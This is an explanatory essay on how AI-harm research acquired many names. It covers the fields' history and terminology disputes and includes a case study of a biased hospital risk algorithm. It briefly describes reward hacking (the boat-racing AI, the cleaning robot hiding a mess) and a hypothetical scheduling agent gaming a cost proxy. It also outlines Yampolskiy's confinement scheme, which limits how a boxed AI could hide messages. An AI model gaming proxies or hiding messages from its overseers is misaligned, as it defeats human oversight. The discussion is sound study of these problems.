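# The many names of AI safety research and their effect on funding and publication

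## What are the different names, and what does each one cover?

Research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm goes on under many names. Machine ethics, friendly AI, AI ethics, AI safety, AI existential safety and alignment all began as names for work on AI. Two older engineering fields, formal verification and safety engineering, address some of the same questions. Researchers come from philosophy, machine learning, law, social science, logic and engineering, and they often publish in different places and use different words, sometimes for the same thing. A recurring complaint is that this mixed vocabulary reduces the work's readership, publications and funding.

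### The fields

Machine ethics is the study of how to build a machine that makes moral judgments, or at least acts on them. The philosopher Susan Anderson, a pioneer of the field, described its goal in 2011 as a machine whose choices are guided by "an ideal ethical principle" or several. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* uses her definition to introduce the field. A typical example is MoralDM, a program by Morteza Dehghani and colleagues. It weighs consequences, as a utilitarian would, unless a choice involves a "sacred value", in which case it follows rules and is less sensitive to how much good or harm an action does. Dehghani's group checked the program's answers against psychological studies of what most people decide. The encyclopedia objects that agreeing with the majority makes MoralDM a model of how people judge and doesn't settle how a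 machine ought to judge.

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for a very capable AI designed to benefit humanity, and for the study of how to build one. Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher, helped found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He asks how the makers of an AI that can improve its own design could give it goals that stay good for people through every revision. "Friendly" is a technical term here and doesn't refer to a pleasant manner. In Yudkowsky's best-known proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, programmers would build a first AI to work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and to act where those wishes agree, instead of writing down human values themselves.

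AI ethics looks mostly at systems already in use. Its researchers ask whom a system harms, whose interests it serves and who is responsible for the damage. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a field built around fairness, accountability and transparency, with roots in critical theory, the social study of science and applied ethics. A standard example is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis software. The programs misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Philosophers often use the name more broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes machine ethics, autonomous weapons, machine consciousness and superhuman AI under the ethics of AI.

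The simplest account of AI safety comes from Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*: a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The people who use the name are mostly machine-learning researchers, and the paper that set much of their early agenda was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It works through five problems with the example of a cleaning robot:

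- The robot may knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (negative side effects).
- It may cover a mess so as not to see it, and collect its reward for a clean room (reward hacking).
- Its owners cannot check every action (scalable oversight).
- It may try out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- What it learned in an office may fail in a factory (distributional shift).

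Conference papers give a rough idea of what "AI safety" covers now. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 papers as AI safety under a fairly narrow definition. Of those, 72% fell under interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) or alignment training.

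AI existential safety is the part of AI safety concerned with human extinction or comparable catastrophe. The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and appears in the research group AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*. It covers the destruction of all intelligent life that began on Earth and any lasting, severe loss of that life's potential. In the typical argument, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini set it out, more capable systems will act for longer without supervision, and their goals will probably conflict with human interests somewhere, partly because more resources help with almost any goal and partly because training already produces systems that pursue the wrong goals. Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, which is characteristic of the field, breaks this argument into premises and assigns a probability to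 each. Such work is rare at the large conferences. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted mainly concern control, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk, though their count leaves out workshops and preprints, where much of this work appears.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values it should, and most people who work on it regard it as part of AI safety. In a widely used method from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. A second model learned to predict the answers, and its predictions were used as the reward for training the robot. The method suits tasks such as a backflip, which people can recognise more easily than they can specify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain its value for language models in the same way, saying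 that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Its practitioners are logicians and computer scientists, and a prominent example of their work is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. Checking that the specification matches what people want is a separate task, which engineers call validation.

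Safety engineers identify the hazards of an aircraft, a chemical plant or a car and try to reduce the risk from each. One of their standard tools is the fault tree, which engineers at Bell Laboratories devised in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the accident at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a reactor loses cooling only when two pumps fail together, and each pump fails one time in a thousand when needed, the calculated chance of losing cooling is one in a million. That figure is right only if the pumps fail independently, which they wouldn't if they shared a power supply.

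The last column of the table lists where each field publishes. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI are large general conferences on AI and machine learning. FAccT and AIES specialise in AI ethics, CAV in verification and SAFECOMP in the safety of computer systems. The fields share venues more than the column suggests. Silva and Oduro found that 97.1% of safety papers and 65.8% of ethics papers appeared at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences.

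| Name | Question asked | Systems in view | Harm feared | Home discipline | Usual venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | How can a machine make or act on moral judgments? | Robots and software that choose between actions | Immoral decisions by machines | Philosophy, computer science | AAAI symposia, edited books, *IEEE Intelligent Systems* |
| Friendly AI | How can a self-improving AI keep goals that are good for people? | Hypothetical superhuman AI | Extinction | None in universities | Institute reports, online essays |
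| AI ethics | Whom does the system harm, and who answers for it? | Systems in use | Discrimination, surveillance, unaccountable decisions | Computer science, law, social science, philosophy | FAccT, AIES, general AI conferences |
| AI safety | How can people prevent harm from AI systems? | Current models and their successors | Accidents, misuse, loss of control | Machine learning | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, preprints |
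| AI existential safety | How could AI destroy humanity's future, and what would stop it? | Systems more capable than people | Extinction or permanent ruin | Philosophy, machine learning, policy research | Books, preprints, institute reports |
| Alignment | How can an AI system come to pursue the right goals? | Language models, agents, future systems | A capable system with the wrong goal | Machine learning | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, company reports |
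| Formal verification | Does the system provably meet its specification? | Programs, chips, controllers | Departure from the specification | Logic, computer science | CAV and similar conferences |
| Safety engineering | What hazards does the system create, and how large is the risk? | Aircraft, plants, vehicles | Death, injury, damage | Engineering | SAFECOMP, *Safety Science*, standards committees |

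### Two faults of vocabulary

Across these fields, one name sometimes stands for several things, and several names sometimes stand for one thing. Psychologists call the first problem the jingle fallacy and the second the jangle fallacy. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the jingle fallacy to Edward Thorndike in 1904 and the jangle fallacy to Truman Kelley, who in 1927 used "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* has newer examples from personality research. Psychologists have measured "orderliness" with both "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", which is a jingle because a spontaneous person may be perfectly tidy. "Grit" and "conscientiousness", as two labels for the same measure, are a jangle.

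The clearest case in AI of several names for one problem is a system that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an AI that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the AI found a lagoon where it could circle for ever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, without finishing the race. Some researchers call this reward hacking and others call it specification gaming. Bostrom had already written of "perverse instantiation", which the AI Impacts glossary illustrates with an AI that makes people smile by paralysing their faces. All three terms fit the boat example, but they are not perfect synonyms, since some writers use "reward hacking" only for systems trained on a numerical reward.

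"Alignment" has several meanings. In parts of machine learning it means lining up two images, which is one reason Silva and Oduro sorted their papers with a language model rather than relying on keywords. The ambiguity is more troublesome among people who all use the word to talk about values. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, often as a formal property to verify, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice and ask whose values the system serves. Older terms made a related distinction. The AI Impacts glossary has separate entries for the "value loading problem", getting an AI to pursue human values, and the "second principal-agent problem", in which a developer wants an AI to fulfil the developer's wishes. Both would now usually be called alignment, though an AI could do everything its developer wished and still serve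 other people badly.

"Safety" is used even less consistently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most AI safety researchers would, if asked, accept the broad definition of any work that aims to reduce harm from AI. But they argue that in practice many of these researchers apply the word mainly to catastrophes from future systems and treat bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal. Silva and Oduro adopt the narrower usage because it determines when AI companies' own safety policies require action. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as "the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes", rather than as a field. That definition concerns settings without an attacker, whereas red-teaming, which consists of attacks, is the second-largest topic among the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*.

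Two studies that sorted many of the same papers agreed far more on what counts as ethics than on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers in their collection to ones that Roytburg and Miller had already sorted. Of the 2,091 that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, 81.1% also counted as ethics in the later study. Of the 1,882 they called safety, only 27.3% counted as safety, while nearly a third went to a separate class for reliability and explanation and about another third to general machine learning. Most of the gap comes from the definitions, since Roytburg and Miller follow a broad agenda that includes robustness and verification, so it doesn't mean that either team made a mistake. Any figure for the size or growth of "AI safety" therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

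### When a second name marks a second problem

Merging the fields' terms could erase distinctions that matter. *Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) warns of this risk in organisational psychology, where scholars have long complained about too many names. Hartman argues that they worry mostly about jangles (different names for the same thing), partly because standard statistical tests can detect them. He says they then mistake real differences for duplication, which adds to the pressure to consolidate terms. He does not deny that some of the duplication is real.

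The same caution applies to AI. Roytburg and Miller pair "transparency", from AI ethics, with "interpretability", from AI safety, because both respond to people's inability to see why a model does what it does. But the two kinds of work can need different answers. Someone refused a loan by a bank's model needs a reason she can understand and contest. A researcher who suspects a model of deception needs an account of its internal computation, which would be of little use to the loan applicant. One reasonable test for a jangle is whether a solution published under one name would serve the people who work under the other. Reward hacking and specification gaming mostly pass this test, while transparency and interpretability pass it only in part. The number of names is therefore not evidence of waste by itself.

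Boundaries between fields have consequences, even where there is a good reason for them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that they influence what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's results and whom the public treats as an expert. Fragmentation, the division of related work among groups that seldom read or cite one another, could therefore cause three problems. Researchers may miss earlier work because a search for one term doesn't find papers that use another. Good work may go unpublished if reviewers don't recognise it as part of their field. And a project may go unfunded because the applicant describes it as machine ethics to a funder looking for AI safety.

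## How did the work come to have so many names?

The names accumulated without an overall plan. Most began when a researcher or small group wanted to reach a particular audience, such as engineers, philosophers, donors or civil servants. A name that suited one audience often put off another, so someone would propose a new one, while the old name remained in existing papers and books.

### The first names

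The phrase "safe AI" goes back at least to 1995, when M. Rodd published "Safe AI—is this possible?" in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a journal for engineers who want to use AI in working systems. The phrase didn't catch on as the name of a field, and the people who took up the subject over the next decade mostly used other words.

Yudkowsky introduced "friendly AI" in about 2001. He worked outside the universities and doesn't seem to have chosen the name with academics in mind.

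The name "machine ethics" came from academics who wanted other academics to join them. In 2005 Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson helped organise a symposium under that name for AAAI, the main American society for AI research. *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published several papers on the subject in 2006, and in 2007 the Andersons made their case to AI researchers in AAAI's *AI Magazine*. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) and the Andersons' edited collection *Machine Ethics* (2011) then made the field better known.

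### "AI safety engineering"

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued at a 2011 conference that machine ethics was a mistaken approach. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach* (Yampolskiy, 2013), the resulting paper, begins by listing ten labels from the previous decade or so: machine ethics, robot ethics, roboethics, computer ethics, computational ethics, cyborg ethics, machine morals, artificial morals, robot rights and "ethicALife".

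The same researchers could work under several of the ten labels. Allen and Wallach helped write works he cited for four of them. They had written about machine ethics for *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, artificial morality for an ethics journal, "ethicALife" for a workshop on artificial life, and moral machines in their book. They seem to have chosen at least the name "ethicALife" to suit its audience. The ten labels also cover more than one subject. For "computer ethics" he cited a *Journal of Business Ethics* article on personal and formal codes, while "robot rights" concerns what people might owe to machines.

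Yampolskiy's own complaint was about the content of the research. He called its apparent abundance "misleading" because the great majority of the papers were purely philosophical. They repeated that the world needed machine ethics, he wrote, or argued over whether a machine's morality should be Kantian, utilitarian or Jewish. He gave no count, so this is his impression. He also opposed the project itself, arguing that people don't share one set of ethical norms, so nobody could pick a code that would satisfy everyone, and that a machine as moral as a person would still do some immoral things. He wanted machines that were "inherently safe and law abiding", and he quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that a shared law mattered more than machines with the right values.

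He proposed a new field, "AI Safety Engineering". One of its tasks would be confinement, which means keeping an AI where it can't exchange information with the outside world unless its keepers allow it. Even then, people would ask it only "safe questions". For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer that she thinks are equally promising, each needing three years of tests, might ask which to try first. She could find out without the AI, though it would take three years longer if she began with the wrong one. The answer is also a single bit, which makes it hard for the AI to hide a message in it. The field's "grand challenge" would be an AI that redesigns itself. Its safety mechanisms would have to survive thousands of generations of changes, and ideally each generation would produce a proof of its own safety that outsiders could check.

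The rest of the paper breaks with philosophy less than its subtitle suggests. Yampolskiy asked for scientific work to supplement the philosophical discussion, and he expected the experts who vetted questions for a confined AI to know the latest work in machine ethics. He mainly wanted to bring practising computer scientists into a subject that, in his account, had belonged to philosophers and science fiction writers. So he urged readers to found peer-reviewed journals and conferences for AI safety. He thought scientists would join once they had somewhere to publish, and would then write algorithms and run experiments.

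A few years later Yampolskiy claimed the shorter name too. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, state that he coined "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering", with "AI Safety" as its short form, in 2010. (The second author, listed with a Microsoft address, looks like a joke about the company's spellchecker.) They concede that others may have used the phrase informally before, but claim that he was, as far as they know, the first to use it in a peer-reviewed publication, and that he made it popular. They acknowledge Rodd's "Safe AI" of 1995 in a footnote.

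The claim that Yampolskiy was first comes from Yampolskiy himself, but it is narrow enough that it may well be right. He was certainly naming a discussion that others had begun. His 2013 paper already refers to "AI safety research" and lists Eric Drexler, Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers as people who had suggested ways of confining a superhuman AI. His claim to have made the name popular is harder to judge, because other people were arriving at it for their own reasons.

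### Replacing "friendly AI"

One of them was Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He was still using the old name in print in March 2014, when the journal *Think* published *Why We Need Friendly AI*, which he wrote with Bostrom. In a blog post that year, *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*, he went through the possible alternatives and found something wrong with each. Most of the replacements contain the abbreviation AGI, for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can handle the full range of problems that people can.

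| Candidate | In its favour | Muehlhauser's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | The best-established name | Brings to mind C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*; sounds whimsical |
| Safe AGI, AGI safety | Easy to understand; governments like to say they fund safety | People may reply that making such a system safe is impossible |
| High-assurance AGI | Computer scientists already use "high assurance" for autopilots and Mars rovers | Nobody will believe that an AGI could come with guarantees that strong |
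| AGI control, superintelligence control | Suggests containment, which most people find more feasible | Sounds like slavery to anyone who thinks conscious machines have rights |
| Ethical AGI | None given | Sounds like philosophy; seems to assume objective moral truths; implies that most of the work is choosing the goal |
| Beneficial AGI | Better than "ethical" | Sounds like cranks who write many words and no mathematics |

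A friend had warned Muehlhauser that the word "safe" would insult other AI researchers by implying that their own work was unsafe. He had never seen anyone react that way, and he settled on "AGI safety" as the name he disliked least.

He also posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum where many of MIRI's supporters gathered, and commenters argued about who the name was for. One commenter talked with parts of the UK government about the risks of AGI and could not use the term "friendly AI" there without undermining the case. The commenter wrote that the name had become an albatross because people who take themselves seriously can't take it seriously, and that it left researchers with no usable name for their work.

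Yudkowsky argued against the name "safe AI". He thought it wrongly suggested that AIs are dangerous for some mysterious reason, and that engineers could stop an otherwise ordinary AI from hurting anyone by adding a module like Asimov's First Law of Robotics. In his view, most self-improving AIs would be indifferent to people and would use the atoms in people's bodies for something else, so designers have to build in the right goals from the start. He also expected the word "safe" to offend the institute's supporters, most of whom were enthusiastic about technology. They had seen campaigners use "safety" against nuclear power and genetically modified food, and to them it meant "You must spend infinite money on infinitesimal risks." He thought experts would dislike the name too, because they know that nothing is perfectly safe, and he couldn't imagine the security specialist Bruce Schneier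 supporting a project called "safe computing". He wrote that "Friendly AI" was meant "to just not sound like anything". If it had to be replaced, he preferred "high-assurance AI" to "safe AI", or perhaps something from Greek or Latin.

Muehlhauser answered that Schneier works happily in a field called "computer security". He thought the noun "safety" implied a reasonable degree of safety, whereas the adjective in "safe AGI" implied complete safety. He granted that "safety" might make people think of a small set of faults to patch, but he thought there would be time to explain why the design had to be right from the ground up once a listener had accepted "AGI safety" as a topic. His main reply was that Yudkowsky was worrying about the wrong audience. He didn't think MIRI would be held back by a failure to please technology enthusiasts. He thought it needed brilliant researchers, and that a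 "whimsical home-brewed term" made them harder to attract. He also cared more about policymakers than Yudkowsky did.

Much of this was guesswork about how strangers would react, but the commenter with the government contacts spoke from experience, as did another who had found that people took "friendly AI" to mean an AI that is your friend or obeys orders. One reader objected that the candidates were not names for the same thing, since a safe AGI need not be a friendly one. The reader argued that the safest AGI would only do work that people already do, and that governments would want exactly that, but hoped instead for a friendly AGI that could outdo people at achieving human goals. A new label could therefore change what people thought the goal was.

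### "AI safety" after 2015

The fullest account of what happened next is a pair of 2026 blog posts by David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was a founding research director at the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The posts are one participant's recollections, and he is not neutral, because he helped promote one of the later names.

As Krueger remembers it, researchers who worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable. They widened it to include ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper with the cleaning robot, as an example. He thinks the attempt partly worked. Yarin Gal, the other research director at the institute, described himself as working on AI safety, without adding "existential".

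Documents from the time support parts of this. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker linked to several web pages to show that "AI safety" had become the accepted name. Four of the links are dated, one from August 2014 and three from the second half of 2015. These dates agree with Krueger's, but they are weak evidence because a paper from 2016 would naturally link to recent pages. The August 2014 page was MIRI's, and its heading used Yampolskiy's longer phrase, "AI safety engineering", which suggests that he had some influence there. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that the subject was becoming more mainstream in 2016, with interest from the Obama administration and the founding of the Partnership on AI, an industry body.

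Muehlhauser's 2014 comments also support the motive. He recommended "AI safety" over "AGI safety" for listeners who didn't know what AGI meant, "in contexts where we don't mind being less specific". He knew he was giving up precision to reach more people. But his comments don't establish why Amodei and his co-authors wrote about a cleaning robot. Machine-learning researchers had good reasons to care about accidents with ordinary robots, whatever they thought about extinction.

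People soon added qualifiers to the wider name. According to Krueger, they began to distinguish "short-term" from "long-term" safety and grouped AI ethics with self-driving cars as short-term, though the two had almost nothing to do with each other. He also objected that the distinction assumed any danger of extinction was far off. The qualifiers did not settle what the name covers, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini still found no consensus on this in 2025.

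### The rise of "alignment"

Someone from MIRI reports in the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* that drafts of the institute's research agenda changed from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" between 23 October and 20 November 2014. The same person recalls that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had suggested the word. Russell's own phrase was "value alignment", but MIRI left out "value" so that people wouldn't think that teaching an AI human values was the whole problem. Another participant later asked Russell, who said that he had not coined the name. Both reports can be true, since he could have passed on a phrase he had heard or read.

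In a reply to the question *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, the researcher davidad traced the phrase further back, to a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter, which had only 18 citations when he wrote. He also dated the term's later spread. Christiano was using "alignment" by 2016, though he still preferred "AI control" for part of the problem, and he renamed his blog from *AI Control* to *AI Alignment* within the next two years. A newsletter adopted the name in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum opened that July. Wikipedia's editors began to use it in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

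"Alignment" first replaced "friendly AI", in 2014, when MIRI wanted a more neutral word. People later came to prefer it to "AI safety" because it was narrower. Krueger quotes his 2021 doctoral thesis, which reported that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the usual name for technical work on existential risk and was more specific to it. The preference was local. The person who asked the question on LessWrong had heard it only from people in that forum's circle, and someone who taught an economics course at Smith College replied that undergraduates found "AI safety" far clearer.

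"Alignment" then became much more popular and much less precise. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger attributes this to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 predicted the next word of a text and did not follow instructions. A user who wanted the French for "apple" had to write a list of English words with their French translations, such as "strawberry" and "fraise", and let the model continue it. The model could do many of the tasks that ChatGPT did later, but it first had to be trained to act as if it wanted to do what people asked. The training methods came from alignment research, and a problem that most AI researchers had thought silly suddenly became central to their products.

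Many of the newcomers used "alignment" to mean getting a language model to do what people want. Krueger objects that alignment concerns only what a system is trying to do, and a well-aligned system can still fail because it doesn't know how to do the task. He also separates alignment from assurance, which is having good reason to believe that a system is aligned. When a company calls its model aligned, he writes, it means that the model seems aligned to the company's own staff. And an AI that follows its user's instructions may not share the user's values, which would matter a lot if people let it act on its own for long periods. He notes that each of these confusions makes the situation look better than it is.

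His explanation is incomplete, because "alignment" had several meanings well before GPT-3. MIRI's 2014 agenda used "aligned" for a system smarter than people that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Yudkowsky used "alignment" for the whole research topic of getting good outcomes from advanced AI, while Christiano used it more narrowly for an AI that tries to do what its operator wants, which he later called "intent alignment". The people who introduced the word had not agreed on its meaning before commercial success spread it.

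### "Existential safety", and why the names keep changing

By about 2020 some researchers wanted a name that nobody could mistake for work on self-driving cars. Andrew Critch and Krueger called their research agenda of that year *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. Krueger recalls that "existential safety" was meant to resist the dilution of "AI safety". Critch wrote in a forum comment that he avoided "AI safety" because he thought it too non-committal, and that he wanted to state plainly that the risk to human existence was not a distant matter researchers could put off. A commenter on *Don't call it AI alignment* judged "AGI existential safety" to be the most popular term that was relatively unambiguous, and was willing to use it until someone found a better one.

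People with an unusual concern adopt a broad name because it will get them a hearing. Others with different concerns start using the name too, as they were invited to, until people can no longer tell from it what the first group works on. The first group then coins a narrower name. The clearest example is "AI safety" and the narrower "existential safety". Both names stay in use because the same researcher has reason to use the broad one when asking a ministry for money and the narrow one when looking for collaborators.

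"Alignment" followed the same course, although nobody had to widen it on purpose. Some of its users noticed early. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?*, Nate Soares of MIRI (posting as So8res, 2022) preferred "alignment" to "safety" but saw the word "slowly sliding backwards on the semantic treadmill" and thought he might soon need another. In *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed two replacements: "aimability" for getting an AI to pursue a chosen goal, and "goalcraft" for choosing the goal. The contributor had asked people on Twitter what "alignment" meant, and the answers split fairly evenly between aimability alone and both. A researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

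The pattern doesn't explain every change of name. Muehlhauser and others thought "friendly AI" sounded unserious, though it had not become vague when MIRI gave it up. Yampolskiy rejected "machine ethics" because he thought its practitioners were doing the wrong kind of work, and many of them went on using the name. The old literature kept its old label in both cases. Someone following MIRI's main line of research has to look under "friendly AI" for work before late 2014 and under "alignment" for later work.

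## Where do machine ethics, AI ethics and AI safety work on the same problem?

The three fields overlap most when a system pursues a measurable stand-in for something people care about but can't easily measure. The best-documented case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Writers on AI ethics and AI safety both cite it, under different headings, and it also raises a question for machine ethics.

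### The hospital algorithm

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The help is expensive, so the health systems rely on commercial software to pick the patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Outsiders rarely see how it works, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had access to one widely used product's scores, inputs and objective for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

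The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's care the following year. The hospital treated a high predicted cost as a sign of great need. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their other patients above the 55th percentile.

The scores predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. Someone who checked only the algorithm's cost predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for white patients, and more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

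Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and his colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including transport, job and child care demands that make appointments hard to keep, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. If two people are equally ill and one gets less care, that person costs less, so an accurate cost forecast makes them look less needy. They conclude that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health."

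To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which no hospital knows in advance, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the gap than as a forecast of what new software would achieve. For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained three predictors that differed only in what they predicted.

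| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs found in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions found there | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of health and cost instead, using the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

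### Three descriptions of the fault

In AI ethics this is bias from the choice of label, the quantity that a model learns to predict. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) treats it as a separate source of racial bias that is harder to detect than the others. Leaving race out of the data, the usual precaution, did not help here. Describing the problem as bias identifies who is harmed and leads to the question of why. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) points out that spending indicates risk only among people who can get care, which depends on things like a steady income and where they live. This suggests that making access to care more equal would help, in addition to changing the software, because spending would then be a better guide to need.

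The description is limited because an audit that compares Black and white patients may overlook others harmed by the same label, such as poor white patients who live far from a clinic. It also gives little idea of what would happen if the software performed better.

That is the question on which AI safety has most to offer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that a system learns from. The hospital algorithm fits that definition, even though it is a statistical forecast with no plans of its own. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of ways in which AI could cause disasters, files the case under "proxy gaming". (It describes cost as one factor in the algorithm, when cost was the very thing the algorithm predicted.)

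Safety researchers expect a bad proxy to do more damage as systems improve. They often cite Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates it with the apocryphal nail factory that met a quota for the number of nails by making tiny, useless ones.

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a precise form of the same effect for forecasts, using the example of software that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences, but is more likely to be arrested again. If the district itself has little effect on how people behave, adding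 it to the model improves the forecast of arrests but worsens the forecast of crime. In the paper's linear case, the general rule is to leave out a piece of information if, given everything else in the model, it goes up with the stand-in and down with the true outcome, or the reverse.

Distance from a clinic could work the same way in a hospital. If two patients have had equal bills in the past, the one who lives further away is probably sicker but will probably cost less in future. When Zanger-Tishler and his colleagues analysed data from Obermeyer's group, the more complex model of cost did enrol fewer Black patients than a simpler one.

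A system that acts could do more harm than one that only forecasts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) sets out conditions under which pursuing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off. Suppose a hospital gave an AI agent control of its appointments and rewarded it for reducing "need", still measured by cost. The agent could succeed by making appointments hard to get. Patients of every race would suffer, so an audit for racial bias might miss the problem. Safety researchers look for this kind of failure, though the hospital study doesn't show that any real system has behaved this way.

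Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single objective with a large collection of requirements, each with its own measure of error, set of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. The system should minimise the chance of failing a randomly chosen requirement, and its makers should test it on requirements not used in training. A hospital could require accurate forecasts of cost and also require that Black and white patients with equal scores be equally ill. Once the cost forecasts met their threshold, improving them further would not reduce the chance of failure, so it could not make up for failing the other requirement. But somebody has to think of that other requirement, most likely someone who knows how American hospitals treat Black patients. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the choice of requirements as an open problem.

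"Misspecified objective" also doesn't identify who is harmed. Silva and Oduro found that safety papers tend to describe harms by what the model does, with words such as "jailbreak", while ethics papers name the people affected. The phrase also suggests that somebody had the right objective in mind and wrote it down badly. The hospital programme existed partly to save money, which is why Obermeyer and his colleagues call cost a reasonable choice. If the health systems wanted savings, the algorithm did what they intended, and the objection is to that goal. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that alignment research concentrates on the reward function and neglects the institutions around a system.

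A researcher in machine ethics would first ask which principle should decide who gets a scarce place. The programmes were meant for the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, the health systems assumed that the neediest patients would benefit most, and the software's makers then used cost to represent need. A better measure of illness would replace cost, but the system would still assume that the sickest patients benefit most. Suppose one candidate is a woman with five chronic conditions who is in the last months of her life, and the other is a man with two, whose diabetes a nurse could bring under control before he loses a foot. A "sickest first" rule would give her the place, while a "greatest benefit" rule would give it to him. The three predictors in the table roughly correspond to the principles of saving money, preventing emergencies and helping the sickest.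 A hospital can use statistics to learn what each principle would do, but not to decide which one it should adopt.

A good principle is not enough either. A hospital that sincerely adopted "sickest first" could still go wrong if it measured sickness by counting diagnoses, because people who seldom see a doctor have unrecorded illnesses. The principle also doesn't settle who has the authority to choose it.

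In this case, "label-choice bias" and "misspecified objective" are nearly two names for the same fault, because both are fixed by changing the target. Machine ethics addresses the remaining question of what the new target should be.

### Two ways of learning values from people

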